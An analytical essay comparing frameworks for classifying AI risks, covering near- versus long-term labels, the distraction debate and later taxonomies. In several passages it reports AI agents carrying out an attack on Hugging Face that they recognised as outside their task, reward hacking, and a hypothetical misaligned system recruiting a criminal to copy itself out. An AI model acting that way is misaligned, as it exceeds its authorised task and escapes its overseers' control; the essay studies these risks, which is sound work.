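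Some responsibility also falls on legislators and governments, whom people tend to overlook when they sort risks into accidents and misuse. Legislators can set fines large enough to deter, and governments can negotiate limits on weapons that make their rivals nervous. Calling a danger structural doesn't excuse them if they understand it and do nothing.

Adding a second question would improve the grid more than adding a new cell. The first question would still be whether a system misbehaved or a person misused it, but "neither" would be an allowed answer. The second, already applied to Clearview, would be whether the risk would have been much lower if one actor had behaved differently.

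| Case | Malfunction or misuse? | Could one actor have made the risk much lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Malfunction | Yes: Uber could have kept two people in the car |
| Clearview's face search | Misuse | Partly: another company could have built a similar one |
| Disaster in the invented race, with both developers fast | Malfunction | No |
| Nuclear crisis caused by better tracking | Neither | Partly: a country can hide its weapons better |
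| Gradual disempowerment | Neither | Probably not |

The answers in the last column don't follow from those in the middle one. The Tempe crash and the invented race disaster both involve a malfunction, but better management at one company could have prevented the first, while preventing the second would take an agreement or a rule that covers both developers. If a "structural" cell were added, anyone sorting the race disaster would have to choose between calling it an accident and recording why it happened.

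*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes each risk by answering several separate questions about it. It lists gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and developing non-linearly. This takes longer than assigning the risk to a single category, but it shows that retraining one model or prosecuting one person is unlikely to be enough.

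The second question is harder to answer than the first because it is about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and people with an interest in the answer will disagree. A company accused of recklessness will say that its rivals would have done the same. An investigator can partly test that claim by looking at what the rivals did. In the Tempe case, Cruise was already putting two people in its test cars while Uber used one, so competition had not forced every company to make the same choice.

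## What "near term" and "long term" measure

The grid's rows separate AI systems by how capable they are. Many writers who use the same two labels mean something else, and some change their meaning halfway through a definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared other researchers' definitions and found four dimensions mixed together:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
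- Impacts: does society feel the effects immediately or much further in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: should researchers consider harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones?

All four are matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone think only the first two are about time. The other two are closer to motives, because they help explain why someone chooses to work on one problem over another.

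### One author, two yardsticks

The clearest example in their table of quotations is a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. He defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those "society is grappling with today", but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced.

These definitions overlap. Society is already grappling with face search, and more advanced AI could make it much worse, so it counts as both near term and long term. The definitions also leave a gap. A harm that today's software causes slowly, and that people first notice in 30 years, counts as neither, because nobody is grappling with it now and it doesn't depend on more advanced AI.

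Other authors bring in different measures. Edward Parson and colleagues described the near term by AI applications that already exist or soon will, and the long term by "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", so their distinction depends on how extreme the advances are as well as when they happen. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called longer-term concerns "less certain". By that measure, a problem could stop being long term just because somebody studied it.

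### Three cases in 2018 and now

The table below scores three of the grid's cases on all four dimensions, first as they looked when Avin gave his lecture and then as they look in late 2026. The scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Capabilities needed | When the effects come | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search engine, 2018 | Existing | Immediately | Known technology, but little public knowledge of anyone using it on this scale | Medium |
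| Face search engine, 2026 | Existing | Immediately, and perhaps for decades | Courts and regulators have documented it | Medium, with far more people affected |
| Loss of control, 2018 | Far beyond existing systems | Probably decades away | An argument and some toy examples | Possibly human extinction |
| Loss of control, 2026 | Beyond existing systems, by a disputed margin | Years or decades away | Experiments and real incidents, but no lasting loss of control | Possibly human extinction |
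| AI-assisted coup, 2018 | Far beyond existing systems | Probably decades away | Hardly studied | The end of a democracy, perhaps for generations |
| AI-assisted coup, 2026 | Beyond existing systems, especially in robotics | Years or decades away | Studied in detail, never observed | The end of a democracy, perhaps for generations |

Loss of control has moved furthest, on every dimension except extremity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. That is a reasonable reaction to the agents' capabilities and behavior, but it would be a strange way to describe the damage, which Hugging Face repaired. A single percentage can't express both, and a reader who hears only "halfway to takeover" will probably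 think it refers to the damage.

The coup scenario has moved less than the table might suggest. Forethought's report made the danger much easier to understand, but a detailed scenario isn't evidence that a coup will happen. The real change is that models are much better at planning and hacking than any available in 2018.

The extremity of both cases is unchanged, because it depends on how bad the outcome would be if it happened. So it can be true in one sense that loss of control is becoming a near-term risk, but misleading to say so without specifying the sense.

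The coup also shows a weakness in the four dimensions, because it might take a weekend while its effects last a century. Prunkl and Whittlestone at first list when an issue arises separately from how long its consequences last, but they then put both under "impacts". It would be better to keep them separate, since it is easy to classify a harm that starts soon and never ends as near term and therefore assume it is temporary.

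### Lasting effects of present systems

Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to the long-term effects of existing AI systems, which neither camp has studied much. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current software perpetuates could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data might change what people expect of privacy.

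Suppose banks use today's software to decide on mortgages, and it wrongly rejects families from certain districts. A family that can't buy a house builds up less wealth to leave its children, who may still be poorer in 2055. Correcting the software in 2030 would help new applicants but wouldn't replace the inheritance those children lost.

The face search engine also has both an immediate harm and a slower one. It already lets a stranger identify someone from a photograph. Over time, a generation may grow up assuming that nobody is anonymous in a crowd, and may then not object when a government makes that official. This slower harm is much less certain than the immediate one, so the product's rating depends on which of them is being considered.

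Such effects might contribute to a global catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing systems could worsen known existential risks. For example, a recommendation system could spread false medical claims during a pandemic, without any AI system escaping human control or becoming more capable.

Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their research in this area, between present-day systems and effects some way off, so they have an interest in calling it neglected. They also ask for more work on the middle of both scales, such as studies of what an industry might look like in five to ten years if current trends continue.

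### The label depends on a forecast

Whether a risk from advanced AI counts as near or long term also depends on when the speaker expects advanced AI to arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that preparing for advanced AI seems much more urgent if progress will be fast or sudden than if society will have time to solve today's problems first.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of prominent AI researchers to argue that superintelligence was too far off to be a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem so early, which a survey about when superintelligence would arrive couldn't settle.

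Forecasts made since then range from a couple of years to most of a century, partly because forecasters answer different questions.

| Date | Who gave the forecast | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (Etzioni's survey) | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said later and 25% said never |
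| October 2023 | Researchers with papers at leading AI venues, 2,778 in all (a survey by the research group AI Impacts) | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| October 2023 | The same survey | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, in the scenario *AI 2027* | AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task | Around the end of 2027 |
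| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic | AI killing all humans | More than 10% within ten years |

The two answers from October 2023, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart, although a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job as well. Much of that gap must come from the wording of the questions, so anyone quoting "what experts expect" could cite either year without misreporting the survey. The survey is also three years old, and none of its participants had seen the models of 2026.

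The faster forecasts come from fewer people, most of whom already believed that advanced AI was close. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises *AI 2027* for asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This criticism overstates the scenario, which also has an ending where people slow down and keep control. Hubinger's figure implies a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, because he must think there is at least a 10% chance that a system capable of killing everyone will exist by 2036.

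Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rightly criticizes journalists for rarely asking where such estimates come from and for assuming that the people who build AI must know best. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, which gives them an advantage in judging the next year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction that others could check.

The slow and fast forecasts are closer than their headline dates suggest. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027, the year *AI 2027* expects superintelligence. Calling the risk "long term" because of the 2047 date ignores that 10%.

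A risk can be years away and still leave too little time to prepare. Suppose a safety rule takes five years to go from proposal to enforcement. (The British case against Clearview has already lasted almost that long.) Legislators can start in 2042 if advanced AI arrives in 2047, but they should have started in 2022 if it arrives at the end of 2027.

### "Real and present"

The labels have also contributed to a dispute over whether talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racist and sexist algorithms. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) quotes her as typical of the side he calls presentists. He calls the other side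 futurists.

The quarrel intensified in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and a one-sentence statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations" (DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*). A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

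*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects more of these reactions. Mark Riedl was concerned that research money and attention are limited, so people must choose their worries carefully. Joanna Bryson called the statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI law.

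The quarrel resumed in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In an interview published as Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru called the companies' warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules meant to restrain it. She would rather hold the companies liable under existing laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic from the political right.

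The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* supports the critics' case with a disturbing example. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and had often bombed them at home with their families. On this account, nobody lost control of the tool. The magazine argues that fear of losing control of AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does what its users want.

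The critics make several independent claims. One is that attention is scarce, so alarm about the future leaves less for the present. Another is that stories about dangerous machines hide the people who build and use them. A third, about regulatory capture, concerns companies' motives. It could be right even if the danger is real, since a company can exploit a true warning, but it fits Coxon badly because he was accusing his employers. Only the claim about attention has had a direct experimental test.

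### What five headlines did to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

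Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

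Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had read about extinction should care less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of headlines about existential risk | Adjusted p-value |
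|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted version accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since testing more makes a fluke more likely. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously.

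Six of the seven effects go in the opposite direction from the one the critics would predict, although only one is statistically clear. The exception is the −0.42 in the second study, which is what distraction would look like but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The third study was larger and didn't reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is compatible with a small distraction effect but not with one of −0.42. Participants also rated only one statement of each kind in the second study, but rated all of them in the third.

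The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The title's "Do not distract" is therefore a little stronger than the results, which show no consistent sign of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and treats the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones as refuted. Hoes told the University of Zurich, more carefully, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

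The design also lets participants rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with months of news coverage.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction is too weak a message to crowd out the others, and campaigners who fear it might do better to talk about those subjects instead. But they wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation, and The Nation has since cited the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could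 threaten humanity's survival.

### Grants, laws and summits

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) correctly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple account of how individuals think, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

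The evidence on institutions is thin and mostly from 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

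These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but they can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in all kinds of AI was growing that year, and the grants might otherwise have grown faster. The two camps also depend largely on different donors. Ford was never likely to pay for research on superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy made advanced AI a priority years before the quarrel became prominent.

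The attention of legislators and officials is a better test of crowding out, because both camps want the same people's time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both sets of concerns, covering bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very capable models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and one was on democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes already dealt with the present harms. This may have been a sensible division of labour, but if catastrophic risks were crowding out present harms, it could have looked the same to those involved.

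A committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also objects that both camps, those focused on near-term risks and those focused on long-term ones, tend to overlook people in poorer countries. Kenya, for example, had damaging misinformation campaigns before large language models existed.

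The critics are probably wrong about ordinary readers but may be partly right about summits. A direct test would compare how regulators divided their staff and hearings between near-term and long-term risks before and after 2023.

### Attempts at a truce

Baum thought the important division was between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who care what it does to society. He proposed that presentists and futurists work together to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, do technical research that applies to any AI system, and build expertise in government. He expected near-term problems to be the better starting point, because they interest more people. Researchers who get into the habit of caring about consequences may still have it when today's long-term AI has become near-term AI.

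One of Baum's examples of research that both sides could support, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has held up well. Reward hacking, one of the problems in that paper, turned up again in the attack on Hugging Face ten years later. But the most vocal people in 2023 were nearly all societalists in his sense, and they were arguing with each other. Baum correctly regarded disagreements among societalists as normal politics, but that doesn't resolve them.

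Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that each side needs the other's work. Today's policies and research habits could shape what happens with much more advanced systems, and people working on present problems could use the futurists' forecasting and contingency planning. For instance, a strict limit on police facial recognition searches would protect people's privacy now and keep a later dictator from inheriting a ready-made surveillance tool.

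Sætra and Danaher recommend borrowing from corporate risk management. A chemical company plans for both a spill next week and the decline of its whole business, without treating either as a distraction from the other. Sætra and Danaher place AI risks on a chart of likelihood against impact, with discrimination as very likely and less severe, and runaway AI as unlikely and very severe. Each risk gets a proportionate response, which can include tolerating it for now.

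A chart like this helps people see where they disagree, but it won't make them agree, because two people can fill it in the same way and still want to spend money on different risks. Suppose a harm that is certain to happen counts as 1 and a catastrophe counts as 10,000. For someone who gives the catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance, its expected harm is 0.01, so the certain harm matters a hundred times more. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10%, it is 1,000, so the catastrophe matters a thousand times more.

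Sætra and Danaher also doubt that their strongest opponents would take part. Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru links their outlook to eugenics. Someone who thinks that even discussing a risk serves powerful interests would see agreeing to put it on a chart as conceding too much.

A narrower agreement may be more realistic for people who disagree that much. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for supporting the same rule for different reasons. Such an agreement could cover, for example, independent audits of algorithms or bans on some military uses of AI.

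California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack comes close to such a deal, though nobody negotiated it. California is using the courts to hold a company responsible for harm that has already happened, which is the remedy Gebru prefers. Cotra considers the same attack more than halfway to a takeover.

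## How later classifications sort the same cases

Five classifications published since 2023 either leave out time or use it to mean something other than near term and long term. They focus mostly on intent and blame, which the grid covers with only two columns.

### What each classification asks

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort risks by accountability. They ask whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. The questions form a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers draw. An engineer starts from a failure they want to avoid and splits it by one condition at a time, so that every possible failure ends up on some branch.

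Their tree has six branches. One covers harm from technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes. The other five cover technology with an identifiable creator: the effects are bigger than the creator expected, the effects are worse than expected, the creator doesn't care about the effects, a criminal turns the technology into a weapon, or a state does.

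Critch and Russell distinguish "bigger" harms from "worse" ones and illustrate each with a story. In the "bigger" story, a chatbot that gives personal advice does well in a six-month trial and then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. It advises whole groups of friends to get some distance from their stress, and they quit their jobs together. The chatbot behaves as it did in the trial but reaches far more people. In the "worse" story, a company gives an email assistant to a billion users, as planned. The assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about each other, and as a result they gradually stop trusting one another.

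The six types improve on the grid mainly by adding a branch for creators who don't care, which makes recklessness a separate category. But six types are harder to remember than two columns, and applying them requires finding out what the creators expected.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by their source: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Malicious use covers only the part of the grid's misuse column where people want to do harm. The other three sources divide up the accident column and add the competitive pressure that the grid leaves out. In an AI race, rivalry pushes companies or armies into choices that are in nobody's interest. Organisational accidents come from an organisation's complexity and poor habits, as at Chernobyl. A rogue AI is a system that people can't control.

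This makes it possible to blame a company's management without blaming its software, or the reverse. The drawback is that the sources overlap. If a company hurried because of a rival, ignored its own safety staff and released a system that escaped control, the resulting disaster would have three of the four sources.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups together risks that the same measures would reduce. Stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI system, so it sorts them by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody has bad intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.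 Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Allan Dafoe argued for a structural perspective in 2019, and Rohin Shah later told David Krueger that the word "structural" sounds like an excuse. Dafoe and Shah's later joint paper accepts structural risks as a category but doesn't try to solve them, because they often need new laws or institutions that one developer can't supply. It also sets mistakes aside because ordinary testing and staged release should make a severe one unlikely.

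Of the five classifications, this one gives the most direct guidance on what to do about a risk, but using it requires deciding what a machine knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include cases where the system picked up an "instinctive" bias in training or where training taught it to believe a harmful act is good. An engineer investigating a failure may struggle to tell such a bias from plain ignorance.

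The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest list: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two groups are close to the grid's misuse and accident columns. The third covers harm from the widespread use of AI across society, such as lost jobs, which is roughly what Karnofsky's "other risks" covered in 2016. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that could do large-scale harm.

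Much of this simplicity comes from the report covering only general-purpose AI and only risks at the frontier of its capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition leaves out.

Slattery and colleagues' causal scheme for the AI Risk Repository classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Each classification also has an "other" option, which makes 27 possible combinations. Timing means a stage in a system's life, as in Yampolskiy's table, so a spam filter that fails the day after its release and a superintelligence that escapes the day after its release both count as post-deployment.

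Classifying who caused a harm separately from whether it was intended makes room for AI systems that cause harm intentionally, which the grid has no category for. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the definition doesn't require feelings or malice. The drawbacks are that 27 combinations are too many to remember easily, and that labeling a risk "other" gives readers very little information about it.

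### Eight cases side by side

Three of these classifications cover only large harms, which Critch and Russell call "societal-scale", Hendrycks and colleagues call "catastrophic" and Shah and colleagues call "severe". The table does not apply those limits, because the Tempe crash would otherwise be missing from half of it. Some placements are stated in the sources, such as putting loss of control under rogue AI, misalignment and malfunctions. Most of the others are judgements that another reader could dispute.

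| Case | Grid | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Near-term accident | Worse than expected, or indifference | Organisational risk | Mistake | Out of scope (not general-purpose AI) | AI, unintentional, timing unclear |
| Clearview's face search | Near-term misuse | Indifference | Poor fit; nearest is malicious use | No place | Out of scope (privacy) | Human, intentional, after deployment |
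| Spying by GTG-1002 | Near-term misuse | State weapon | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Near-term accident | Bigger than expected | Rogue AI and organisational risk | Misalignment | Malfunction | AI, intentional, mostly before deployment |
| Loss of control of an advanced system | Long-term accident | Worse than expected, or indifference | Rogue AI | Misalignment | Malfunction | AI, intentional, before or after deployment |
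| Coup by the head of an AI company, whose system obeys | Long-term misuse | Criminal weapon | Malicious use | No place | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Nuclear crisis caused by better tracking | No cell | Nobody mainly responsible, or state weapon | AI race | Structural risk | No clear place | Human, unintentional, after deployment |
| Gradual disempowerment | No cell | Nobody mainly responsible | AI race | Structural risk | Systemic risk | Other, unintentional, after deployment |

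Only the spying case is easy to classify under every scheme. All of them treat it as deliberate use, because people chose the victims and wanted the data. Bengio and colleagues mention it in their chapter on cyberattacks, without naming the group.

The attack on Hugging Face is an accident in the second column and intentional in the last, and both labels are right. It is an accident in the grid because no person wanted it, and it can count as intentional in the Repository's scheme because the agents carried it out in pursuit of a goal. "Misalignment" covers both facts, because METR found that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. None of these labels covers the warnings that OpenAI missed, so the case needs a second label, organisational risk, in the column for Hendrycks and colleagues. Retraining the agents would not fix the failure inside the company, where staff saw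 a message board in May but leaders didn't learn what it meant.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish. After the July case, they could keep their three categories but would have to update what they say in one of them.

The remedies for the Tempe crash depend on how it is classified. If it was a mistake, the remedies that Shah and colleagues list are better capabilities, automatic checks on the system's actions, staged deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. If it was an organisational risk, the remedies are audits, several layers of defence and a better safety culture. The NTSB found faults of both kinds, so either label alone would omit some of its findings. The Repository's timing question does not help choose between the labels, because an unfinished car on a public road is arguably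 both before and after deployment.

Neither Clearview nor the coup counts as misuse under the definition of Shah and colleagues, which covers harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. Clearview developed its search engine and sells it for the purpose it intended. The fictional Dr Reeves runs the project that builds the AI system he uses to take power, so he isn't acting against the developer's intent either. Nor is his system misaligned, because it does what its developer wants. A president who used a company's model to take power against the company's wishes would fit the definition of misuse, but the head of the company doing the same thing would not.

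This gap is understandable in a developer's plan for its own models, since every measure in the plan depends on the developer wanting to prevent harm. But a law or public inquiry that used the same four categories would have the same gap. The grid defines misuse more vaguely, as people deliberately using AI unethically, and that definition covers both cases.

Critch and Russell's label "indifference" fits Clearview best. In their story about it, a company's automated experiments show that it gains users when it causes them problems that only its own tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Clearview's business is different, but it too has continued despite objections from the people affected. "Indifference" doesn't imply that the company wanted to hurt anyone, but it still sounds like an accusation. Clearview would certainly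 dispute it, and an accusation is harder to apply evenly than a neutral word like "intentional".

Four of the five schemes have some place for cases like the nuclear crisis and gradual disempowerment, where harm occurs without a malfunction or a culprit. Slattery and colleagues can code such harm as "human, unintentional", but that code doesn't distinguish it from an engineer typing the wrong number. Their separate list of harms by subject does include competitive dynamics. The word "race" fits the nuclear case well but is slightly misleading for disempowerment. Competition would lead companies to replace their staff, but a monopoly that needed no workers could have the same effect.

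Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, a label that can obscure deliberate cases. They note that someone could direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, as do Shah and colleagues, who give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. For such mixed cases, Shah and colleagues recommend combining the remedies for each part.

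### Would two people sort the risks alike?

The Repository's team has sorted more AI risks than anyone else in this comparison. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases and preprint archives. The search, together with references and early suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 articles. They used software that learns from reviewers' choices to put the most promising articles first, and stopped after screening 7,945. With later recommendations, the collection reached 74 documents by the March 2026 version, published in *Patterns*. All but five appeared after 2020.

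The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in these documents by cause, with 35% intentional, 35% unintentional, and the rest unclear. As the sources describe them, 42% of the risks are caused by AI systems and 38% by people, and 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. Coding a risk as caused by an AI system can be misleading, since people designed the system, and the team says that its scheme simplifies harms that people and AI cause together.

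Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users would agree on these labels. They did compare two reviewers at an earlier stage, when deciding which articles to keep, and the two agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91%). Agreement this high can occur by chance, especially when both reviewers give nearly every article the same answer.

Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben each sort the same 20 risks into accidents and misuse.

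| | Ben: accident | Ben: misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: accident | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ana: misuse | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

They agree on 8 + 6 = 14 risks, so their observed agreement is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. Now suppose they had ignored the risks and handed out the same numbers of labels at random. Ana calls half of the risks accidents and Ben calls 60% accidents, so both would say "accident" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Both would say "misuse" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Their chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

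kappa = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben reached 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is too little to rely on if a law or an insurance policy depends on the label.

The 91% agreement is less impressive after the same correction for chance. If each reviewer had rejected nine in ten articles, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and their kappa would be about 0.5.

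People can often fix low agreement by clarifying their definitions. Perhaps the four risks that Ana calls misuse and Ben calls accidents all involve companies that knowingly took a dangerous gamble. Ana and Ben could adopt a rule that such gambles count as misuse. If Ben changes those four labels, they agree on 18 of the 20, and kappa rises to 0.8. A rule that such gambles count as accidents would have produced the same agreement with the opposite labels. So kappa measures whether people apply a definition consistently, but it can't show that the definition is a good one.

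Kappa is also hard to compare across schemes. If both people use each of four classes equally often, chance agreement is only 0.25, so agreeing on 14 of 20 cases would give a kappa of 0.6 instead of 0.4. They would probably agree on fewer than 14, though, because four classes offer more ways to differ.

### Databases of real incidents

The Repository collects risks that people have written about. Incident databases record harm that happened or nearly happened, so they could in principle show how often AI causes harm with and without human intent.

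The AI Incident Database, one of the best known collections of AI incidents, held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports by March 2026, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Some of its editors' classification schemes can record an attacker's intent, and the MIT tracker applies the Repository's question about intent to the database's incidents. But the editors have not settled on one scheme, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none covers the whole database. Totals by intent are much harder to find than totals by kind of harm.

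Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined that database with two others, one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The larger of two Claude models coded every incident using the Repository's list of 24 kinds of risk, and the smaller one independently coded a tenth of them.

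The two models agreed on the kind of risk with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. The larger model and a human coder reached 0.92 across all the labels on 100 incidents. This is good evidence that people and models can apply the 24 kinds consistently, given a detailed codebook, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because one company made both models and they may make the same mistakes. The comparisons also didn't test intent, which was not one of the labels.

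Agreement was lowest on which organisation had deployed the system, at 0.66 in one of three runs. This matters for the grid because deciding whether an incident was misuse usually means first deciding who was using the system. In a case where hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, the AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues ignored the databases' own labels and took their definition of a deployer from European law.

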